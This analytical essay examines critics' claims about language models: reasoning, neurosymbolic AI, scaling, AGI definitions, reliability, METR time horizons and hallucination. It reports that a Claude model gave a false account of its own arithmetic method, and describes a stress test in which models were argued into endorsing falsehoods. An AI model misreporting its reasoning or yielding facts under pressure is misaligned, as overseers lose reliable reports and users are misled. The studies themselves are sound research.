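Critics have used the experiments and gaps described here to support claims of very different strength. The strongest is that language models cannot reason. If reasoning means combining known facts and rules in steps to reach conclusions that nobody supplied, this claim is false. It was already hard to defend when o1-preview solved planning problems written in random letters, and the mathematics of 2026 refutes it. If a critic still calls all of this very sophisticated pattern matching, then pattern matching can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the label no longer gives any reason to expect a system to fail.

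The claim that models do not reason as people do is probably true. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. People also misreport how they reach their answers, so the model's method of adding sets it apart from people more than its false explanation does. These findings matter a great deal to psychologists and to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its stated reasons. They do not mean that the answer is wrong or that the method will stop improving.

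The claim that models reason unevenly is the best supported of the three. GPT-5 still planned better when problems used familiar wording, and models that could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi lost track of the moves when they carried them out themselves. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Uneven performance on everyday work is a matter of reliability and needs separate evidence. But the particular gaps have not lasted. GPT-4 failed at three-digit multiplication in 2023, o1-preview failed at long plans in 2024, and the leading reasoning models failed at olympiad proofs in early 2025. Critics who used each gap to argue that the method could not reason have had to find another, but the narrower claim that the models' abilities are uneven has been right each time so far.

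## Whether reasoning models with tools still count as scaled language models

The models that solved planning problems written in random letters and proved open theorems differed from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers had trained them to reason at length, and many could also run programs or check proofs. Gary Marcus sees their success as support for his long-held view that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules. His opponents think it supports their own view, because a language model still does most of the problem-solving. Who is right depends on what the critics said would fail.

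In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus wrote that his 2022 essay on deep learning hitting a wall was about scaling "as it was then defined", meaning more pre-training data and more computation. If the essay criticized only that kind of scaling, reasoning models are not evidence against its argument.

But his earlier objection went well beyond pre-training. In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus considered improving GPT-2 with better network designs as well as more data, and concluded that "a more fundamental rethink is required". He also doubted reinforcement learning, the method later used to train reasoning models. It worked in closed games such as Go, but he thought that an unexpected practical problem, like the air filter the Apollo 13 crew had to improvise, was well beyond "knowledge-free deep reinforcement learning". He could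 argue that this phrase doesn't describe o1, which had learned from an enormous amount of text before its reinforcement learning began.

### What each addition contributes

| Addition | How it works | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A training program rewards answers that pass a check | Makes successful ways of working more likely |
| Long reasoning | The same network writes thousands of tokens before it answers | Gives the model room to try an idea, notice a mistake and start again |
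| Code execution | The model writes a program, and a computer runs it and returns the result | Exact arithmetic and long routines without slips |
| Search over attempts | The system produces many candidate answers and keeps the best | Turns occasional success into frequent success |
| Proof checker | A program such as Lean accepts or rejects each step | A dependable verdict on each attempt |
| Harness | Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and gives it files, tools and notes | Lets the model work for hours |

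The additions depend on one another and on pre-training. If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no correct solution to reward. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, sixty independent attempts give it about a 95% chance of at least one correct proof (1 − 0.95^60). But somebody has to find the correct proofs among the sixty, about three on average, which is hard without a checker.

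Comparing scores with and without tools shows roughly how much the tools contribute. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 scored 88.9% on that year's AIME mathematics exam without tools and 98.4% when it could run Python, so running code removed about six in seven of the remaining errors. The much larger jump from GPT-4o to o1 on the previous year's exam involved no code. For Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, tools raised the score on a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam from about 25% to about 39%. Those tools included web search, so part of that gain probably came from looking things up.

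The evidence on harnesses is mixed. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares two commercial programming harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with METR's own default harnesses. The simplest default lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. METR measured time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither commercial product seemed to do better than METR's defaults. But on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra did far better with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

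### Marcus's claim of vindication

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as program code or logic. Marcus argues for such systems on the grounds that networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic programs generalise well but are poor at learning. In 2020 he illustrated this with a simple network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given 1111, it returned 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A program that sets its output equal to its input copies any number correctly.

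On this view, a Python interpreter gives a language model what it lacks. Marcus reports that ChatGPT without code filled a crossword grid with the non-word "RCRCT", while o3 wrote a program and produced proper grids. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had mocked hybrid systems and said that recent progress came from data and not from "people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that OpenAI did exactly that in 2023 when it gave ChatGPT a code interpreter. François Chollet, who created the original ARC benchmark, agreed that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. Marcus added that this combination might not lead to AGI, and that keeping the language model at the core might be a mistake.

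Marcus was less cautious in April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line file that he called the product's kernel, with 486 branch points nested up to twelve deep. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In a post on X that the aggregator traeai reproduced, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

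These counts are poor evidence, because most large programs contain hundreds of branches and the number of lines doesn't measure how much the code contributes. METR's simple loop did about as well with the same models. That result counts against the idea that Anthropic's half a million lines explain the advance, though it doesn't show that tools are useless, since METR's harnesses also let models run programs. A better test would be to put a much older model into Claude Code and see how far it got.

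Belle and Marcus (2026) make the case more carefully in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They describe the field as a "broad church" that includes networks trained to respect logical constraints, language models that translate problems into formulas for a separate solver, and AlphaGeometry, which its developers at Google DeepMind called neuro-symbolic. In a footnote, they acknowledge a debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. They write that they "gloss over the point here," but the claim that o3 vindicated Marcus depends on it.

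### The case against counting it

Marcus's July essay drew a sceptical response in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*. One commenter remarked that if a Python interpreter was a win for Marcus, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. Another recalled Steve Jobs's description of computers as bicycles for the mind and said that language models benefit from tools too. The comparison is a good one, because a spreadsheet improves an accountant's results, but we don't conclude that the accountant's mind is partly a spreadsheet.

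A third commenter accused Marcus of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that language models benefit from code. Others showed that his hybrid position was not new by quoting passages from 2001, 2018 and 2022 in which he had called for combining networks and symbols. In 2018, he compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, a useful tool but only one among many. The commenter accepted the correction.

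The harder question is whether a model that writes its own programs is the hybrid Hinton had in mind. The interpreter contains no knowledge of crosswords, and nobody wrote rules about them for o3. The network learned to write the program, much as it learned to write English. Hinton's remark therefore holds up fairly well if he meant that people should not hand-code their knowledge of a task, although his mockery of hybrids in general has aged badly. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the same thing. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". d'Avila Garcez (2025), an advocate of neurosymbolic AI, separates true integration from hybrid systems in *Neurosymbolic AI*, and puts a language model whose work a proof assistant checks among the hybrids.

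If any use of a symbolic program made a system neurosymbolic, virtually every neural network would qualify, even GPT-2. Marcus noted in 2020 that people use such programs to specify and run nearly all of them. He therefore requires direct use of symbols, and calls GPT-2 a pure language model. But he also counts making repeated attempts and combining their results as borrowing from symbolic AI. Long reasoning is mostly the same network producing more tokens in a loop, which is also how GPT-2 produced text.

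### What *The Next Decade in AI* asked for

The 2020 paper is the best evidence of what Marcus wanted built. He proposed four steps:

- a hybrid architecture that combines learning with operations on symbols
- a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, resting on partly innate frameworks for time, space and causality
- machinery for reasoning with that knowledge
- cognitive models, which keep track of the people and things in a situation and how they change

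Marcus's main example of knowledge and reasoning was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984. People spent thousands of person-years writing common-sense facts into it in formal logic. Once they had also translated the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* into logic by hand, Cyc could infer what the characters believed at particular moments. Marcus, Davis and another colleague had proposed axioms about containers, such as that two separate objects cannot overlap in space. A machine might use these to work out that water leaves a closed kettle through the spout, even if it had never encountered a kettle of that shape.

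The paper supports the first step of Marcus's argument. It already listed AlphaGo, Google Search and OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot as hybrids, so he was not broadening the term when he applied it to o3 five years later. However, if some of the most famous AI systems of 2020 were already hybrids, predicting that hybrids would be important was hardly bold.

In April 2026 Marcus said that the first step had been taken and that the other three would follow in time. Developers of the leading models have not announced anything like the innate frameworks or hand-written axioms he proposed, yet their models do much of what he thought required these components. He wrote that a system able to turn a plot summary from Wikipedia into a detailed account of who knew what, and when, would be a major advance. Any leading model of 2026 will do this on request. Marcus can point out that these models learned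 from more than text and may have formed cognitive models internally. But he had argued that developers needed to work towards cognitive models deliberately, and compared waiting for them to emerge from more text to "waiting for a miracle".

Marcus wrote that the lack of cognitive models was "bleak news" for anyone who hoped to feed a transformer's output into a separate reasoning system, though he limited the remark to transformers "in their current form". This passage fits the vindication especially badly, because a transformer that writes code for a Python interpreter is very close to that design. *On Gary Marcus*, a Neon Vagabond post by a blogger who favours hybrids, objects that turning text into structured data is a translation task, which transformers do well whether or not they understand the text. It adds that the field has moved towards hybrids only through "precisely the methods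 he does not advocate".

Marcus repeated his preference in July 2024, when DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out". A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language.

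The 2020 paper also contains a better test than counting tools, which is to work out what the parts of a successful neural network do. Marcus wrote that if the parts correspond to the machinery of symbol manipulation, the symbolic approach shares credit for the success, and if none of them do, it has lost. So far the evidence is mixed. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models mark a person and that person's attributes with matching internal labels, which resembles binding a variable to a value. But the Claude model that added 36 and 59 did not follow the rule schools teach. The symbolic approach therefore gets partial credit on this test, for a mechanism the networks learned without anyone building it in.

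### How the meaning of scaling changed

Marcus's opponents have been just as flexible about what "scaling" means. In June 2022, Alexander described the scaling hypothesis as the idea that "GPT-like AIs get better with scale", and measured scale by the number of parameters. By November 2024, some insiders doubted that this would continue. The investor Marc Andreessen said that several models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". That month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged the debate over whether scaling had hit a wall, then said a new scaling law was emerging for the computation a model uses while it answers. In January 2025, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA spoke of three scaling laws, covering pre-training, later training and reasoning at the time of use.

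Once "scaling" covers all three, almost any improvement that uses more computation confirms that scaling works. That makes the broad claim as hard to refute as the claim that any system with a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic.

The broad idea was not new, however. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and it named learning and search as the two that keep improving. Marcus quoted the essay in his 2020 paper, so he knew the claim in that form. The success of reinforcement learning and search is consistent with Sutton's view, so people who held it have nothing to withdraw. Anyone who expected bigger pre-trained models to be enough by themselves should acknowledge that they have not been. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came close to saying so in December 2024, when he told a conference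 that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

Marcus, too, conceded in the New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.* (September 2025) that scaling "worked for a while" and had produced impressive improvements from one GPT model to the next. He thought it had since run out, and noted that Grok 4 had a hundred times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. The original scaling curves predicted something like that. In 2020 OpenAI found that loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is computation. A hundred times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by about a fifth, since 100^(−0.05) is about 0.79. A gain that modest may not be worth the money, but it doesn't show that scaling has stopped following the curve.

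### Redefinitions of general intelligence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related charge about AGI. Their standard is a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that some people have since weakened the idea by equating AGI with high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

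Legg and Hutter expressed their definition as Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate it, because no general method exists for finding K, so anyone testing a real system needs a substitute, and using one does not by itself mean abandoning the definition.

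The dates also weaken the charge that OpenAI adopted an economic definition of AGI to rescue a disappointing language model. Its charter defined AGI in April 2018, ten months before GPT-2, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That standard is also demanding, and the systems of 2026 have not clearly met it.

A better example of a changed standard is Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement, reported by The Information in December 2024, to define AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit may be a convenient measure for a contract, but it depends on prices and competition as well as intelligence. Critics have also added a criterion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fault current models for lacking persistent goals of their own, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula measures only how much reward an agent earns from the environments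 it is given.

### Alexander's five forecasts

Alexander ended one of his 2022 replies to Marcus with five forecasts, each with a probability. The first two have a deadline of 2030. The others concern whatever system most people eventually agree is AGI.

| Forecast, shortened | Probability | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A deep-learning language model is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Met |
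| Such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps beats a ten-year-old | 66% | Probably met on the comparison with a child, but not formally tested |
| AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Likely, though people do not yet agree that AGI exists |
| The same, with no paradigm shift centred on deliberately adding Marcus's kind of neurosymbolic system | 66% | Depends on what counts as Marcus's kind |
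| The same, with no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Depends on what counts as a paradigm shift |

The first forecast was easy to judge. Marcus had agreed that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, and in April 2026 called Claude Code, running a recent model, "genuinely impressive". For the second, Alexander suggested comparing a model with a child on questions like those Marcus had asked GPT-3. GPT-4 got all fifteen of the old prompts right in 2023, but nobody seems to have given a new set to both a current model and ten-year-olds. "Few or no" errors is also too vague to test until someone sets a number.

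The third will be hard for Alexander to lose. Chen and colleagues think AGI has arrived and Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree, but every system that anyone now proposes as AGI grew out of language models like GPT-3. Alexander would lose only if people rejected all of these systems as AGI and a quite different method then succeeded.

The definition of neurosymbolic AI matters most for the fourth. If a code interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, developers deliberately added what Marcus wanted, which counts against Alexander. If the system must follow Marcus's four steps of 2020, nobody has built one. Alexander's wording also requires a paradigm shift centred on the addition. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning produced the largest measured gains, so Alexander probably has the stronger case, although Marcus, who wrote of Claude Code that "the paradigm has changed,"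 would disagree.

The fifth forecast contains two standards, which lead to different answers. Alexander allowed only the minimum additions needed to handle more than short pieces of text, such as sensors or longer inputs. Training a model to reason by reinforcement learning goes well beyond that, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called o1 "the beginning of a new paradigm". But Alexander also explained that the system's "brain" would differ from the AI of 2022 by not much more than the AI of 2022 differed from the AI of 2015. Transformers did not exist in 2015, so this second standard allows large changes. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT months before Alexander made the forecast.

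The fourth forecast adds a condition to the third, and the fifth adds a stricter one, so the three probabilities can be split into separate outcomes. Alexander gave 40% to AGI from deep learning with no further paradigm shift, 24% to AGI from deep learning with the neurosymbolic shift Marcus favors, 26% to AGI from deep learning with some other shift, and 10% to AGI that did not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning. So he did not think scaling alone was likely to be enough. If reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as a paradigm shift and a Python interpreter does not, events so far match the outcome he gave 26%.

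## Reliability

Language models that can prove theorems still sometimes invent court cases or tell voters the wrong deadline, usually without any sign of doubt. In late 2026, this unreliability is the objection critics press hardest. Marcus was already complaining about inconsistent answers when he tested GPT-2, so critics did not adopt this objection as a fallback, but it used to be part of a much bolder argument.

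### How the wording changed

In February 2020, Marcus described the knowledge in networks like GPT-2 as "arguably useful and certainly impressive, but never reliable". That August, Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". They repeated a colleague's comparison of GPT-3 to an improv actor who has only read about the world in books. Such an actor fakes whatever he doesn't know, so nobody would take medical advice from him just because he was playing a doctor.

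In that article, Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 gave erratic answers because it learned correlations between words "and nothing more". They claimed that GPT-3 could not work out what happens in the world and that people therefore could not trust its answers.

The first claim later weakened. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus considered the technology too flawed to transform the economy but useful for coding and brainstorming. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, June 2025), he discussed Apple's puzzle experiments and acknowledged that many people also make mistakes on a Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But he argued that people invented computers to do such things without mistakes, and that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's dependability. That is a sensible standard for a product, but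 it is higher than the one in the bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022, which asked only for reliability at least comparable to a person's.

By November 2026 the argument was largely about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalled warning that language models "lacked reliability" and thought that studies showing poor returns on investment seemed to support him. He granted that there was a case that things were improving, but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors were spending. In 2020 he and Davis had denied that more data would produce trustworthy intelligence, whereas his 2026 position is compatible with a model becoming trustworthy in 2032. Returns on investment are also a poor measure of reliability, as they are of intelligence.

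### Average skill and dependable skill

Suppose two assistants each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One always fails on the same ten, which are all about tax, while the other fails on a different ten each time. They are equally accurate, but the first is much easier to work with because its user can send the tax questions to someone else, whereas the second assistant's user has to check every answer.

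Real models fall between the two. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and succeeded in only some runs on the rest.

In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed measuring reliability by counting how many tasks an agent completes on every one of several attempts. In their test, τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but under 25% on all of eight attempts. If each attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would complete only about 2% of the tasks all eight times (0.61^8), so it was evidently dependable on some requests and erratic on others.

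In early 2026 Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues extended the idea to twelve measures. These covered repeated runs, reworded instructions, how predictable the failures were and how much harm they did. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Fodor cites an analysis of an early ChatGPT in which slight paraphrases changed between 20% and 40% of the answers, though that model is now several generations old.

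### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single action. The chance of making an error grows with the number of steps, as it did on the Tower of Hanoi. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

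Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the system catches and repairs, and f the share of correct steps that it spoils by "correcting" them. After checking, the error rate per step is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. The table starts from e = 1%.

| Self-checking | Error left per step | 100 steps without a mistake | 1,000 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
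| Catches 90% of errors | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Catches 99% of errors | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| Catches 90% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps | 1.09% | 33% | 0.002% |
| Catches 90% of one half of the errors and none of the other half | 0.55% | 58% | 0.4% |

A good check helps a lot, which is probably one reason reasoning models do so much better on long problems. But a check that catches nine errors in ten is worse than no check if it also ruins one correct step in a hundred. The last row represents a model that misinterprets the task and repeats the mistake when it checks its work, so those errors survive. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem for the steps of a proof because its checks don't depend on the model's interpretation, but most office work has no equivalent.

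The independence assumption also matters. If a system makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it finishes 57% of 100-step tasks. Clustered errors raise the average success rate and, if users can learn which tasks the errors cluster in, make the system easier to use.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

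METR's time horizons are the most cited measure of how long a task an agent can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model try the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time at a task length of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

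| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | A little over an hour | About 11 |

A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that if a model made errors at a constant rate throughout a task, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. The measured ratios are larger, so long tasks are not just chains of equally risky steps. The third that GPT-5 always failed suggests that the model cannot do some of them at all.

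Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon only about two and a half times, so reliability appeared to lag behind ability. The widening gap is partly an artefact of the curve used to estimate the horizons. METR found that the 80% figure depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks, which the curve can fit only by becoming flatter. Replacing Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The failures were nonetheless real, as Opus 4.6 could do 12 hours of skilled work half the time but still occasionally failed at jobs that take a few minutes.

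The individual figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model, even though it had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed it and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation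 tried.

In November 2026, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that work requiring judgement lagged behind coding. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures differ from a slip in a long calculation, and extra attempts won't help a model that can't tell which attempt is best.

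Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR warns of this itself, and adds that its horizons describe what a newcomer to a project could do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which relied on an index of other benchmark scores. Still, as forecasts of what an AI employee can do unsupervised, the horizons are considerably too long.

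### Why models state falsehoods

The most common failure ordinary users see is a confident false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to two causes.

Pre-training leads models to state some falsehoods even if every training text is true. No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model can give the date only if it has learned that fact. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model with realistic confidence should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More data will repeat some of these facts, but there will always be others that almost nobody has written down.

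A model could still answer "I don't know", but models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues blamed this on how most benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a model that is 10% sure gains on average by guessing. They suggested deducting points for errors. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t sure. At t = 0.75, an error loses three points, so a model that is 50% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1).

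In OpenAI's figures from that year, o4-mini answered 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than o4-mini, but only about a third as many wrong ones. A leaderboard that ranks models by correct answers would have placed o4-mini higher, even though it was less reliable.

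The problem persisted at the time of the American midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

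Voting rules vary by county and change from year to year, so language models learn them poorly from training. Chatbots can look the rules up, which makes their high error rates harder to excuse. But the threefold difference between ChatGPT's and Claude's error rates suggests that much of the error comes from how companies set up their products rather than from something all language models share. A fair human comparison would put the same questions to the staff who answer election-office phones.

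### Giving up a fact under argument

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models keep to a plain fact when a user argues against it. The test used five falsehoods: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. Each model first rejected the claim. The researchers then challenged the model up to 20 times without offering evidence about the claim itself. They appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained on data cannot check whether the data are right, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing.

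All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a Sun circling overhead. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on every older model, and didn't give in even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They eventually gave in after longer arguments about whether they could know anything at all.

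Sokol and colleagues counted a model as one that "gave way" whether it endorsed the falsehood or only suspended judgement. Conceding, after a long discussion of Descartes, that one can't be certain the Earth is round is different from saying that it is flat. One failure in five runs also counted, so the study establishes that these failures happen but not how often. The researchers also kept adjusting their prompts until they worked, which few users would do.

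Sokol and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that most would keep the belief while admitting they had lost the argument. That seems likely for 2 + 2 = 4, but people do yield to other kinds of pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judging the length of lines went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time. For a chatbot's users, it matters that the newer models were harder to talk out of a fact after only four months, and that a sufficiently determined user could still do it.

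### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as design, video and data work. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, released in November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

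Both sides can use these numbers. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the failure rate is still 58.7%, down from 97.5%, so a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would find most of the results worse than a professional's. Human professionals would also score below 100%, because the index compares work with one professional's finished project, and a second professional would sometimes fall short of the first.

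Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a more demanding standard: the performance Epoch AI would expect of an employee. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met that standard, including the two named in the title, which were then at the top of its index of AI capabilities. A high average is enough to score well on an index, but an employee has to be good at nearly everything in the job, including the parts that nobody wrote down.

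### Shrinking errors or a lasting residue

Optimists think that the remaining errors are disappearing in the same way as the earlier ones. If each generation of models eliminates a similar share of them, the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% or 99% success should grow at about the same pace as the length they can complete with 50% success. METR expects this to hold at high success rates because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. GPT-5 fits this pattern, as it could complete tasks about 25% longer than the previous best model could at both levels.

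Marcus has attributed the failures to limitations inherent in language models. If he is right, the error rate on easy tasks should level off above zero even as models improve on harder ones, and the gap between the 50% horizon and the horizon at higher success rates should keep widening. Even a very low minimum error rate would make long tasks unreliable. If a model could never do better than one uncorrected error in 200 steps, it would finish 100 steps without a mistake at most 61% of the time, and 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

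People also seem to have a minimum error rate. One alternative curve in METR's analysis caps every model's success rate at 99.5%, and the analyst took the idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. Hospitals and airlines manage such error rates with checklists and second opinions. A persistent error rate would therefore set language models apart from people only if it were higher, or if second opinions didn't catch the errors. The second possibility is more worrying, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

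Comparisons over longer tasks are less clear, partly because METR's timings leave out the people who failed. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, looked for the task length at which a model falls behind METR's human testers, whose success also declines as tasks get longer. This method produced the absurd number in the title. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes. These data don't show whether the models are more or less reliable than a competent person over a day's work.

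Almost everything researchers have measured twice has improved, including freelance work and resistance to bad arguments, which favours the optimists. But the two views differ mainly about what happens at very low error rates, which few of these tests can detect. In March 2026 METR's whole set had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short. With 3,000 tasks of a few minutes each, a model stuck at one failure in 200 would fail about 15, and a model that had reached one in 1,000 would fail about three.

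## Data efficiency and learning after training

A language model needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it is useful. It also usually stops learning when its developer releases it, whereas a new employee gets better at a job over the first few months. Critics objected to the amount of data required before GPT-2 existed, so they did not invent that objection after losing arguments about grammar and reasoning. Some of the most prominent people in AI now object to the lack of learning after release.

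### An objection older than GPT-2

Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about deep learning, the first being how much data it needs. As an example, he made up the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can immediately say whether their best friend has a schmister. Deep learning, he wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. But seven-month-old infants in his own experiments had learned abstract, language-like rules in two minutes.

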